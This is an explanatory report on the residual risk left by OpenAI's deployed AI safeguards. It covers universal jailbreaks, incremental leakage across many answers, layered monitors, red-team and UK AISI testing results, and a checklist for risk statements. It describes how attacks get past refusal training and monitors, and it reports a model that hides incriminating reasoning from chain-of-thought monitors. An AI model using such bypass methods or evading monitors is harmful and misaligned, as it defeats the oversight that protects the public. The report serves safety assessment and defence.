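# Residual risks of deployed frontier AI safeguards: unknown universal jailbreaks and incremental information leakage

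## What residual risk means for a safeguarded AI model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It can help a chemist plan an experiment or a programmer find a flaw in software, and some of the same help would serve someone who wanted to spread a disease or break into a bank. Companies that release such models therefore add safeguards, which are measures that stop, detect or deter harmful use. These include training the model to refuse, checking its answers with software, banning accounts and limiting who may use which capability. Safeguards do not stop all harmful use, and the risk of harm that remains once they are in place is the residual risk. A developer that wants to release the model has to describe that risk and decide whether it is low enough.

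The term "residual risk" comes from safety engineering. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, gives the usual definitions. It defines residual risk as the risk that remains after risk reduction measures, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. NIST's *residual risk*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, uses nearly the same wording for computer security. On this view, every product carries some residual risk, and "safe" means only that the risk is tolerable.

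ISO/IEC also break the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. The scheme carries over to AI models fairly well. Exposure depends on how many people with access to the model try to misuse it. The hazardous event occurs when one of them gets help that the developer meant the model to withhold. The harm may still be avoided or limited if the developer notices and bans the account, or if the person fails in the laboratory. Reporting only how often the model refuses therefore covers just one part of the probability.

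The guide fits AI models less well when it comes to deliberate attacks. It asks suppliers to allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and its examples of predictable users are children, the elderly and people with disabilities. AI models also face some attackers who study the safeguards, find a way past them and post the method online. The probability of harm can therefore change after release even if the product stays the same.

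### Risk before safeguards, after them, and by decision

The risk before safeguards is what could happen if anyone could use the unprotected model. Developers estimate it with capability tests, often on a "helpful-only" version trained to answer everything. They look for uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of success over what they could do without it. For example, in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the public report on the product's tests and safeguards at release, OpenAI treated the product as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. At that level, a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI chose the rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The rating describes the model without its safeguards, so it does not measure residual risk.

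Residual risk can also include weaknesses that nobody has found. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), an Indian edition of ISO's general risk vocabulary, includes a note that residual risk "can contain unidentified risk". A developer can fix every weakness that testers found in an AI model's safeguards and still face the ones they missed.

A risk becomes an accepted risk only when someone decides to take it. The Bureau of Indian Standards defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk" and adds that accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review. The decision does not change the size of the risk, so two companies could face the same residual risk even if only one accepts it. (Residual risk can also be called "retained risk", which blurs the distinction a little.) Unidentified risk is awkward to accept, because nobody can make an informed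 decision about a particular weakness they have never seen. A developer can at most accept a class of risk, such as "some method of attack that we have not found", and give reasons for thinking the class is small.

Residual risk also depends on whose measures the statement counts. Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, separates the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user's own. The same split applies to the many businesses that build products on someone else's AI model. OpenAI, for example, lets these businesses attach an identifier for each end user to their traffic, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the whole business. If a business leaves out the identifier, OpenAI can't do this. A developer should therefore not count a protection that depends on someone else turning it on.

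### One request through the layers

Suppose a secondary-school teacher asks how a measles vaccine prepares the immune system to recognise the virus. The safeguards OpenAI described for ChatGPT agent would handle the question roughly as follows.

The first safeguard is the model's own refusal training. OpenAI trained the model to refuse every request for help with weapons and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, which serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The model answers a request for a general explanation of vaccines because that is neither help with weapons nor detailed, actionable help on a dual-use topic.

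Next, a fast topic classifier checks whether the exchange concerns biology. It does, so the system escalates it. This doesn't mean the teacher did anything wrong, since the classifier flags both harmless and dangerous biology. But anything the classifier misses never reaches the next layer, so OpenAI set its threshold to catch at least 95 percent of biology content, even though this also escalates more ordinary traffic.

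A reasoning monitor does the second check. A monitor is a separate model or classifier that checks prompts and outputs and can block them; this one analyzes the content and sorts it into a taxonomy of biological threats. The most serious category is weaponization, followed by high-risk dual-use biology, which includes help with designing or propagating a self-replicating agent. General scientific explanations are the lowest category. The teacher's answer falls there, so the monitor doesn't block it. The two-stage check covers the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and the final output.

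OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an additional, earlier safeguard for higher-risk uses. Classifiers monitor the model's internal activations while it writes. If a pattern suggests harmful content, the system pauses the text on the user's screen, runs a separate check, and either blocks the answer or lets it resume. At worst, the teacher would notice a short delay.

Account enforcement applies to users rather than individual messages. Automated systems and human reviewers scan conversations for signs of misuse, and OpenAI may ban a user or, in extreme cases, notify the police. A single question about measles gives them no reason to act, but fifty probing questions from the same account might give them one.

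Vetted access is the last layer. A teacher would not need it, but a vaccine laboratory might, because the ordinary product would withhold the detailed troubleshooting that its staff need. OpenAI lets such organisations apply, checks their security and purpose, and then gives them fuller answers on dual-use topics while still blocking weaponization. This layer loosens safeguards for a few people so that they can stay strict for everyone else. It also gives attackers another way in, since they could take over a trusted account.

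How much protection several layers of safeguards give depends on how much their misses overlap. As a hypothetical example, three layers might each miss one harmful request in ten. If their misses are independent, one request in a thousand gets through all three. If they all miss the same requests, one in ten still gets through. Independence is doubtful because attackers look for inputs that fool several layers at once. OpenAI train the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" them, which is a sensible aim, but only testing can show how far it succeeded.

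ISO/IEC ranks inherently safe design above guards because even well-designed guards can fail, and people can defeat them. Nearly all the layers above are guards. The dangerous capability remains in the model, as the helpful-only test versions show, and the safeguards are meant to keep users from reaching it.

### Why developers fear the universal jailbreak most

A jailbreak is an input or strategy that makes a safeguarded model give help that its developer meant it to withhold. Usage varies on how many safeguards an attack must defeat to count as a jailbreak. Some of OpenAI's robustness tests attack the model without its monitors, so a success there is a jailbreak of one layer. Residual risk concerns jailbreaks that get harmful help past every layer to the user.

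Jailbreaks also differ in how many requests they work for. A narrow jailbreak works for one request or a small class of requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds across many prohibited requests "without needing to be redesigned for each one". A method that works for most requests in one field but fails everywhere else falls between the two. OpenAI consider it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model based on deep learning, and aim to make finding one slow and expensive.

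Universal jailbreaks are especially worrying because causing severe harm is thought to require many interactions with a model. A threat model is an account of who might cause which harm with the model, and how. The threat model that OpenAI built with biosecurity experts for ChatGPT agent implies that an attacker would have to keep probing and using the model for weeks or months. In cybersecurity, OpenAI estimate that real uplift takes "dozens to hundreds" of turns. An attacker could find a universal jailbreak once and reuse it at every turn, but would have to build a new narrow jailbreak each time, which OpenAI argue makes the effort required rise exponentially.

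Whether "exponentially" is right depends on what happens when a turn is blocked. Suppose each turn gets past the safeguards with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the attacker needs $n$ turns. If a single block ends the attempt because the attacker loses both the account and the work, the chance of finishing is $p^n$. With $p = 0.9$ and $n = 50$, that is about 0.5 percent, or nearly 200 full attempts for one expected success. If the attacker can simply retry a blocked turn, they need about $n/p$ tries in total, or 56, which is hardly a deterrent. The argument therefore depends heavily on account enforcement and on attackers being unable to save their progress and continue under another account. A universal jailbreak defeats the argument in either case, because at $p = 0.999$ an attacker gets through all fifty turns without a block about 95 percent of the time.

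The premise about many turns is uncertain, and OpenAI call it a hypothesis in both 2026 system cards. It seems plausible for a novice, who needs help at every stage and cannot tell good advice from bad. It is weaker for an expert who lacks one piece, because a single narrow jailbreak might supply that piece. OpenAI allow for this in the threat model for Astra, the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. They prioritise broadly reusable attacks but still count task-specific failures that enable a consequential step toward severe harm.

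### When nothing fails and the information still gets out

Incremental leakage is harmful information that someone assembles from many answers, each of which looks acceptable alone. In a harmless example, a school sets up an AI tutor that may give hints but may not write out a finished proof. A student who asks for a dozen hints, one at a time, and copies them out in order will have the proof, even though the tutor followed its rule in every message.

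A jailbreak succeeds when a safeguard lets through a particular answer that it should have blocked. Incremental leakage can cause harm even when the safeguard judges every answer correctly, because answers that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination. A monitor's recall, the share of truly harmful items that it flags, could therefore stay at 100 percent while the leakage continues. A developer that reports only recall and refusal rates would miss the problem.

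Failed and outflanked safeguards also need different remedies. A developer can fix a failed safeguard by reproducing the input, patching the gap and testing again, but an outflanked safeguard leaves no bad input to patch. The developer can allow fewer individual answers, which also denies answers to teachers and vaccine laboratories, or it can judge several answers together. OpenAI has moved some way toward judging them together. *Path to Astra* (2026), a statement OpenAI published two days before that model's release, reports wider context for the monitors that watch high-risk users. This helps only as far as the developer can link the related requests. The threat model in the Astra system card has a user combining permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools", and when a person spreads the questions over several accounts, or over several companies' models, each monitor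 covers fewer of them.

The risk from incremental leakage depends on who is asking. A novice often won't know which pieces of information to request or how they fit together. An expert might, but may also need the answers less. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more a person can assemble with the model's answers than the same person could with a library and a search engine.

A capable attacker would probably combine the two methods, using permitted questions for most of the task and a jailbreak for the few steps that the safeguards block. A developer that studies each method alone and finds both too difficult for an attacker may have missed the combination.

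### Who writes the statement, and in what order

OpenAI describes its safeguards in full in an internal Safeguards Report. The main readers are the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership, who decide. The public system card summarizes the safeguards but omits details that would help an attacker. For ChatGPT agent, the question was whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is OpenAI's version of tolerable risk. For Astra, OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for public launch. The decision need not be a simple yes or no. Before Astra's release, for example, OpenAI delayed parts of the work so that it could strengthen protections, and it restricted the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

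Outside readers, such as customers who build on the model, regulators and independent researchers, have to judge the same claim with less evidence. The developer therefore has to explain in its public statement what it tested and what it is assuming.

To prepare a statement of residual risk, a developer first uses the threat model to list the risks that could remain. It then tests for universal jailbreaks by red teaming, which means authorised attempts to break the safeguards to find weaknesses. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or tasks on which an attack obtains the prohibited help. Because testers find only some of the jailbreaks that exist, the developer must also estimate the chance that an undiscovered one remains. Leakage across many answers needs its own measurements and limits. After release, the risk also depends on how many people attempt jailbreaks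 and on the length of the remediation window, the time from an attacker's first use of a jailbreak to the fix that stops it. The developer needs all of this before deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable and then writing the public statement. The decision may rest on a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable for a stated use, with evidence for each claim.

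## Listing the risks that remain

A developer has to list the remaining risks before it can decide whether they are acceptable. The most useful published example is the passage headed "Sufficiency of Risk Mitigation Measures" in the ChatGPT agent system card of July 2025, where OpenAI names five risks that remain after its biological safeguards and gives a reason for accepting each one. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated most of the list, dropped one item and added another.

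A developer's reasons for tolerating the remaining risks deserve more attention than the list of risks, because readers can check the reasons, whereas almost any developer could write "unknown jailbreaks may exist". Some of OpenAI's reasons rest on tests. Others rest on expectations about what attackers or staff will do, or on policy choices about where to set limits. An expectation may well be right, but it should count for less than a test that the safeguards could have failed.

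### Six risks and the reasons for accepting them

The first remaining risk is that someone discovers a universal jailbreak after release. OpenAI accepts this risk for three reasons: such jailbreaks will be hard to find, users who seek dangerous biological content may get banned, and the company expects to hear of publicly discovered jailbreaks and fix them. The first reason is mostly an expectation. Testers found universal jailbreaks in early versions and OpenAI patched them, but that doesn't show how hard the next one will be to find.

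OpenAI tested the claim about bans by sending two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process. Every active tester was queued for human review, and staff banned the accounts. The test was fairly easy because people who spend their working day trying to extract weapons information are easier to spot than someone who asks carefully and rarely. The claim about fixes is an expectation, and it covers only jailbreaks that become public. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private won't submit it to a bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI also looks for jailbreaks in live traffic, which is the most likely way to catch a private one.

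Policy gray areas are topics on which experts disagree about what the model should withhold. The risk is that the rules permit dangerous content. OpenAI accepts this risk because its rules err on the side of caution, so it thinks the model is more likely to refuse a harmless question than to answer a dangerous one. The red-team results give this some support, since testers flagged 25 cases of over-refusal. They also hint at under-refusal, since 16 of the testers' submissions scored above OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI either patched each one or decided on review that the policy allowed the content, but it doesn't say how many fell into each group. Every submission it allowed was a gray area in practice, because the content scored as risky but the policy permitted it.

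OpenAI calls the risk from incremental leakage low because novices in a quiz experiment gained no significant uplift from ChatGPT agent. But a test of novices is weak evidence about experts, and OpenAI's threat model includes a pathway in which the model helps experts directly. OpenAI gave the same reason for GPT-5, although the safeguard tests it reported for that model did not include a new novice experiment. By August, its assessment therefore relied partly on an expectation that the ChatGPT agent result would carry over to GPT-5.

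The fourth item concerns text outside the final answer. While an agent works, the user can watch a summary of its reasoning and a record of its actions, which OpenAI together calls the trajectory. The user could briefly see disallowed biological information there even if the system then blocks the answer. OpenAI believes this text is unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm. A developer could test this expectation without much difficulty by collecting the trajectories of blocked queries and asking biologists to grade them as if they were answers.

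Trusted access makes the safety of the whole system depend partly on who is admitted and how well they protect their accounts. OpenAI considers the risk minimal because its conditions are strict and its vetting covers biosafety and security. This assessment reflects a policy choice and an expectation that the policy will work. The programme was still a plan in both 2025 cards, so the policy had not yet been tested with participants.

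GPT-5 was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology to be offered through the API (application programming interface), which lets other businesses connect their software to the model. This added a risk because, when harmful requests come from a business, OpenAI may not know whether the business or one of its customers is responsible. Optional end-user identifiers help OpenAI tell them apart. OpenAI said it would recommend these identifiers to a business after repeated harmful requests and might revoke access if the business declined. It could also demand identity or payment information. Under some customers' agreements, OpenAI screens the model's output but keeps no copy, which presumably leaves investigators with less evidence.

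OpenAI says that its red teaming validated these measures, but the API campaign it describes had 19 testers with biology doctorates look for jailbreaks and judge how much useful information an attacker could get. This does not measure whether OpenAI can tell a malicious business from an innocent one with a malicious customer. A test of the stated risk would set up businesses of both kinds and count how often OpenAI acted against the wrong party.

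### How the lists changed in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers the first model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity, and it includes a new list. The table compares this list with the two from 2025 and shows the basis for each reason. The comparison is imperfect because the 2025 lists concern biology rather than cybersecurity.

| Remaining risk | ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) |
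|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown universal jailbreaks | Mostly expectation | Mostly expectation | Mostly expectation |
| Policy gray areas | Policy choice | Policy choice | Partial remedy, no reason for accepting the rest |
| Incremental leakage | Test | Test of an earlier product | No reason; labelled "under-studied" |
| Text visible in the trajectory | Expectation | Not listed | Not listed |
| Trusted access | Policy choice and expectation | Policy choice and expectation | Expectation |
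| Developers and end users in the API | Not listed | Test of a different question | Not listed |
| False alarms from monitors | Not listed | Not listed | No reason |
| Failed identity checks and returning users | Not listed | Not listed | No reason |

OpenAI is franker in some ways in its 2026 list. In 2025, it called the risk of incremental leakage low. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it calls this risk "mosaic decomposition" and concedes that an attacker might get some help by breaking a complex campaign into many low-risk steps. It had also described the risk of a bad actor gaining trusted access as "minimal", and now says there is a "non-zero chance" of it. But for several of the new entries, OpenAI gives no reason for accepting the risk, so readers have little basis for judging its size.

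The entry on false alarms is an exception, because figures elsewhere in the card show how serious the problem could be. On a set of difficult examples, the cybersecurity monitor's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) was 37.1 percent for users' prompts and 24.1 percent for the model's responses. At 24.1 percent, reviewers get about three false alarms for every correct flag. Real traffic probably contains a smaller share of harmful material than the test set did, so the ratio there could be much worse. OpenAI points out that this extra work can delay the detection of a malicious user. Harm could then occur before anyone reads a correct flag.

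OpenAI also changed one of its reasons for accepting unknown universal jailbreaks. In 2025 it relied on banning people who *attempt* to get dangerous content. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it says users who *succeed* in jailbreaking the model will still face detection and enforcement. This is less reassuring than it seems because the monitor's flags trigger the deeper analysis of a session, so a jailbreak that evades the monitor could prevent the flag as well as the block. OpenAI's threat investigators and other account signals might still catch such a user, but OpenAI would need to show that they work when the monitor has flagged nothing.

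Neither OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) nor its GPT-5.6 card lists the remaining risks in its discussion of safeguards. OpenAI concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and reports in the GPT-5.6 card that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, expects further red teaming to find more jailbreaks like those it had already reported. The card also gives the monitoring system's recall on difficult examples as 94.8 percent for biology and 80.6 percent for cybersecurity, which means the system missed about one in five of the harmful cybersecurity examples. A reader can assemble a list of remaining risks from these remarks, and the card reports far more testing than the 2025 cards did, but it does not give a reason for accepting each risk.

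The reason for accepting a risk can also go out of date while the risk remains. In 2025 OpenAI accepted gray areas because its policy was conservative. In tests without monitors, GPT-5.5 avoided over-refusing in 91.7 percent of harmless biology cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, did so in 98.9 percent. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of safe responses to dual-use biology prompts fell from 92.6 to 91.1 percent. This trade may be a good one, and the monitors may make up for the drop in safe responses, but a developer would need to check that the 2025 reason still held before using it in a 2026 list.

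OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that some monitors read. Any monitor that depends on this reasoning could therefore lose some of its value. This residual risk concerns misbehaviour by the model more than misuse by people, because OpenAI found it mainly by instructing the model to evade monitoring. The overview also treats harmful cyber actions as a risk whether they come from misuse or from the model itself, so a list of remaining risks should include harmful actions that nobody requested.

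OpenAI wrote all of these lists using closely related threat models. If it overlooked a pathway in 2025, every later card could omit that pathway too, so agreement between the cards is weak evidence that the list is complete.

### Walking each pathway through each layer

A more systematic list starts from the threat model. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI described how different attackers might proceed and which steps they would have to complete. It called a step "critical" if failing at it would slow or deter the attacker, it was common to several types of attacker, and AI could play a central part in completing it. OpenAI then asked which weaknesses in its own systems an attacker might exploit at each step.

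The developer can use the same material to list the remaining risks. It draws a grid with the steps of every pathway down the side and the safeguards along the top. In each cell it writes what the safeguard would do at that step, how the safeguard could fail, and what evidence there is that it works. "We tested this", "we expect this to work", "our policy allows this" and "this safeguard does not apply here" are all acceptable entries. The list then includes every step where no safeguard has been tested and every step where testing found failures.

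An attacker who takes over a trusted account at a vaccine laboratory weakens four safeguards at once. Refusal training offers less protection because the laboratory has permission to receive detailed answers on dual-use biology. The monitor should still block weaponization, but it lets those detailed answers through. Account enforcement looks for suspicious requests, and misuse is harder to spot because a laboratory that works on viruses routinely sends requests that would look suspicious from anyone else. Vetting approved a different person. The remaining protections are the block on weaponization and the chance that someone notices a change in the account's behaviour. The developer can list "takeover of a trusted account" as a specific risk and identify the evidence it needs, such as a trial of whether staff notice when a tester starts using a laboratory's account.

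The exercise also reveals gaps in published lists. OpenAI's threat model for ChatGPT agent names several attack routes: downstream probing, incomplete policy coverage, spreading activity across accounts, hijacking the agent or misusing its tools, taking over accounts, returning after a ban, and jailbreaks. Its list of remaining risks clearly covers incomplete policy coverage and jailbreaks, and arguably covers probing, under incremental leakage. It omits agent hijacking and returning after a ban. It mentions account takeover only indirectly, through the security of trusted participants, and the use of several accounts only as a means of incremental leakage. The GPT-5.3-Codex list added returning users seven months later. OpenAI may have covered the other routes in its internal report, but a reader of the public list cannot tell whether OpenAI judged them negligible or forgot them.

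Writing down the opposite of each claim the developer makes for its safeguards is a quick way to check the grid. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI claimed that users cannot cause severe harm by the modelled pathways, that enforcement would catch any failure before severe harm occurred, and that security controls further reduce the chance of someone stealing a "helpful-only" copy. The opposites are that users get harmful help, that enforcement comes too late, and that someone steals an unprotected copy. The published list covers the first at length but has no entry for the other two.

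### What the grid leaves out

A grid treats each safeguard separately, so it can hide failures that several safeguards share. The clearest shared component is the policy. OpenAI used one taxonomy of biological threats to train the model's refusals, build the monitors and pick out accounts for review. If the taxonomy puts a dangerous topic in the wrong category, all three may let it through, and training the layers separately does not prevent this. Policy gray areas are therefore more serious than their minor place on the published lists suggests.

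The figures for ChatGPT agent show how much depends on such overlaps. Testers with biology doctorates had written a set of challenging prompts, and the model alone gave an unsafe response to 12.1 percent of them. The topic classifier caught 96.0 percent of biology content, and the reasoning monitor caught 83.8 percent of the harmful items in its own difficult test set. An item has to get caught by both to be blocked, so together they would miss

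$$1 - 0.960 \times 0.838 \approx 0.196,$$

or about 20 percent, if their misses were independent. If the model's failures were also independent of the monitors' misses, then $0.121 \times 0.196$, or about 2.4 percent of the challenging prompts, would get through everything. If the monitors missed exactly the prompts on which the model failed, the figure would be 12.1 percent, five times as high. The three numbers come from different test sets, and the monitors get several chances to catch a conversation, so neither result is an estimate of the real rate. The calculation does show why a developer should run one set of harmful prompts through all the layers together.

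Safeguards can also fail together because of the way a system runs. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation that tested ChatGPT agent, found that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which made that monitoring a potential single point of failure. OpenAI reports that its monitors' reliability is above 99.9 percent. It would help to know whether the system lets messages through or holds them back when a monitor breaks down, since the risk is different in each case.

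Known faults need their own place on the list because "unknown jailbreaks" doesn't cover them. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI says its residual-risk section outlines any unaddressed vulnerabilities from FAR.AI's testing, but the section contains only general categories. It also omits a jailbreak UK AISI found that evaded every layer, which OpenAI was still patching when it published the card. Similarly, the list in the GPT-5.3-Codex card mentions only "undiscovered" universal jailbreaks, although testers had found six complete ones against one of the monitors. OpenAI decided that these six were no obstacle to release and that it would fix them later. Other safeguards might have stopped those attacks, so releasing the model was not necessarily a mistake. But developers have more information about known faults than about any other remaining risk, so it makes little sense to leave them out.

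Some configurations go untested because safeguards keep changing while people test them. After UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI updated them, but UK AISI could not verify the final configuration because the version OpenAI supplied was misconfigured, though OpenAI says the final configuration blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its separate red-team campaigns. For GPT-5, OpenAI reused the monitors from ChatGPT agent without testing them further with the new model. Testers of the GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards worked with earlier models, and OpenAI thought the change of model would probably not affect the results much.

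One release can also contain several configurations. OpenAI gave two of the three GPT-5.6 models classifiers that monitor internal activations, but not the smallest, Luna. It also lets users retry prompts that run into the safeguards on a less capable model. Offering this option may be sensible, but the list should cover what a determined person could get from the weaker model. Products also change after release. In late September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. An always-on agent gives an attacker different opportunities from a chat window, so the developer should go through the grid again for it.

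The last addition is a list of everyone for whom the safeguards are weaker or absent. The first entry is trusted users, who in OpenAI's programmes for GPT-5.6 are still monitored and blocked from getting the most dangerous help. Their number can grow. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, wider access for defenders was expected to follow the first group of Astra's cyber testers. The list also includes staff who work with helpful-only versions, anyone who might steal such a version, and the customers of businesses that omit end-user identifiers.

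### A checklist of entries

The entries below cover the risks in the published lists and the risks those lists omit. If an entry does not apply to a developer's product, the developer should record why. If the developer lacks the evidence described in the right-hand column, it should say so and identify the expectation or policy choice it is relying on instead.

| Entry | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
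| Universal jailbreaks that nobody has found | Red-team results with the testers' skill, access and hours; an estimate of the chance that one remains |
| Narrow jailbreaks at a critical step | Tests of each critical step, including for an expert who needs only one answer |
| Policy gray areas | How often experts disagree on the same cases; a count of cases that reviewers rated as dangerous but the policy allowed |
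| Incremental leakage | An uplift test on the current model, with novices and experts, over a realistic period |
| Text visible before a block | Expert grades for everything that users saw during blocked queries |
| Missed items and false alarms | Recall and precision on a described test set; the time from a flag to human review |
| Trusted access | Who qualifies and what they can unlock; trials of the vetting and of account takeover |
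| Developers and end users in the API | The share of traffic with end-user identifiers; a test of whether staff act against the right party |
| Multiple accounts and returning users | Trials in which testers split a task across accounts or come back after a ban |
| Agent hijacking and tool misuse | Tests of the full agent with its tools switched on |
| Failures common to several layers | The share of one set of harmful prompts that passes every layer; what happens when a monitor breaks down |
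| Known faults without a fix | The number and severity of the faults, the layers each one defeats, and a date for the fix |
| Untested configurations | The differences between the tested and released versions; a retest of whatever changed |
| Unprotected copies of the model | Who can use them, how the developer logs that use, and tests of the security controls |
| Harmful actions that no user requested | Tests of the model's behaviour when it acts on its own, and of the monitors that watch for it |

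## Testing for universal jailbreaks and reading the results

The first item on the checklist, undiscovered universal jailbreaks, requires red-team results along with the testers' skill, access and hours. Without those details, the results are very hard to compare. One team might find only partial weaknesses in 40 hours while another finds a universal jailbreak in six. The first team may have faced better safeguards, but it may also have had a harder target, less access to the system or less knowledge of it.

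### What testers have to achieve, and with what help

Whoever runs a test must decide how many requests a jailbreak has to work on to count as universal. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI asked four private red-team organisations for attacks that produced prohibited output on "multiple examples", and used this as a first filter before trying the attacks on longer tasks. For the ChatGPT agent bug bounty, OpenAI set a more structured target, a single strategy that would take a researcher up a "ladder" of several steps. UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would have met almost any definition, because it worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI supplied.

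The meaning of "no universal jailbreak found" depends on how many requests a method must work on to count as universal. A method that works on eight requests out of ten qualifies if the rule is "multiple examples" but not if the rule is "all ten". The stricter the definition, the less a developer can claim from finding no universal jailbreak. Reporting the share of requests that the best attack covered would be more informative, whether or not the developer calls that attack universal.

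Some campaigns hardly measure how broadly a jailbreak works. OpenAI had 16 experienced red teamers with biosafety-relevant doctorates look for universal jailbreaks in ChatGPT agent, but each chose one biological-risk rubric and tried to score as highly as possible on it. They made 110 submissions that they considered unsafe. A high score shows that a tester got dangerous material on one topic, which a narrow jailbreak could have achieved.

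The results also depend on who writes the queries. OpenAI supplied them for UK AISI's tests of both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.5. This is reasonable, since the developer knows best what it intends to withhold, but such a test can't reveal a dangerous topic the developer left out.

A jailbreak may get past the safeguards but make the model less useful, for example because its answers become vague or it loses track of the task. Testers can measure this by giving the model the same tasks with and without the jailbreak, with blocking switched off in both cases. The attacker loses almost nothing if the scores are close, but in effect has a weaker model if the scores are much lower with the jailbreak.

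Some testers get the same access as any customer, while others can also see how the safeguards respond. The 16 testers of ChatGPT agent used a pre-release version of the ordinary web interface. The four organisations that tested GPT-5.6 used an endpoint that mirrored the product but also showed them the reasoning monitor's chain of thought and the classifiers' real-time labels for their text. A customer whose answer is blocked has to guess which layer blocked it.

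The time it takes to find a universal jailbreak depends on the testers' experience. OpenAI's outside red teamers work on successive launches and build up knowledge of its taxonomies and safeguards. They probably achieve more per hour in 2026 than they did in 2025, so if they find a universal jailbreak faster, the safeguards haven't necessarily got worse.

Finally, fixes need testing. A fix may fail to stop the original attack, or it may stop that attack but leave a close variant working. Rerunning the original attack can detect only the first problem. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described checking for both problems, with regression tests to make sure earlier jailbreaks stay fixed and a new wave of attacks from its latest internal attackers. It also said it was working with industry partners on a common jailbreak rating system. Until one exists, readers can grade a reported jailbreak by its breadth,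 the capability it preserves, the effort it took and the access its finders had.

### Four rounds of government testing

UK AISI has the longest public record of testing OpenAI's safeguards. It began testing the biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of them about configuration faults that let malicious content enter or leave the system without triggering moderation.

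The table gives the findings that OpenAI published for four releases. The first two rows concern biology and the last two cybersecurity.

| Release | Universal jailbreaks UK AISI found | Effort reported | State of the fixes when OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Seven | Four rounds of attack and patching | OpenAI had patched all seven and planned further tests |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Several against the model alone; one jailbreak evaded every layer | None given | OpenAI was still patching the one that evaded every layer |
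| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | One, which also worked in multi-turn agentic use | Six hours of expert work | OpenAI had updated the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the final configuration |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | At least one in every round | Often within hours | OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the reported jailbreaks; UK AISI expected to find similar ones |

At least some of the seven attacks on ChatGPT agent came from UK AISI's early work on an older model, o3, with an earlier set of safeguards. These attacks were later reproduced in early versions of ChatGPT agent, which shows that jailbreaks can survive a change of model. This helps testers, who can start before the new model is ready, but it helps attackers just as much.

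OpenAI reported that UK AISI's jailbreaks bypassed GPT-5's refusals without reducing its capability, but that the generation monitor flagged the resulting content. Only one attack also evaded the monitor. OpenAI added that developing this attack would in practice have raised numerous flags and eventually led to a ban. Because this claim is about enforcement, it gives no reason to think the other safeguards would have stopped the attack.

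The GPT-5.6 results are the most serious of the four. UK AISI's jailbreaks supported long agentic tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared to preserve the model's performance on public benchmarks of offensive cybersecurity. The results count against OpenAI's safeguards on breadth, capability and effort. Of the four measures, only access favours OpenAI, because UK AISI could read the monitor's reasoning, the classifier labels and the exact wording of the policy.

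The table doesn't establish that safeguards weakened from 2025 to 2026, because cybersecurity may be harder to guard than biology, since so much legitimate defensive work resembles an attack. In separate biological tests of GPT-5.5, expert red teamers could still make the model itself fail with sustained effort, but OpenAI says the safety reasoning classifier identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. None of the four system cards in the table reports that UK AISI confirmed that the released version blocked the latest jailbreaks it had found.

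### Contractors, contests and bounties

The GPT-5 campaigns show how much the number of jailbreaks found depends on what the developer counts as one. OpenAI's 19 testers with biology doctorates worked on the API over ten days and shared their discoveries in a chat channel. In about 380 hours, they reported 46 potential jailbreaks, or one every 8.2 hours. Most of the reports contained some prohibited biological content, but OpenAI judged that only three contained information specific and actionable enough to be of practical use for weapons development, or about one every 127 hours.

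OpenAI says that the generation monitor would have blocked all three. Running a finished attack through a monitor shows whether the monitor catches that attack, but not how the tester would have responded to the block. A live test of the complete system is harder for the safeguards to pass because the attacker can adapt.

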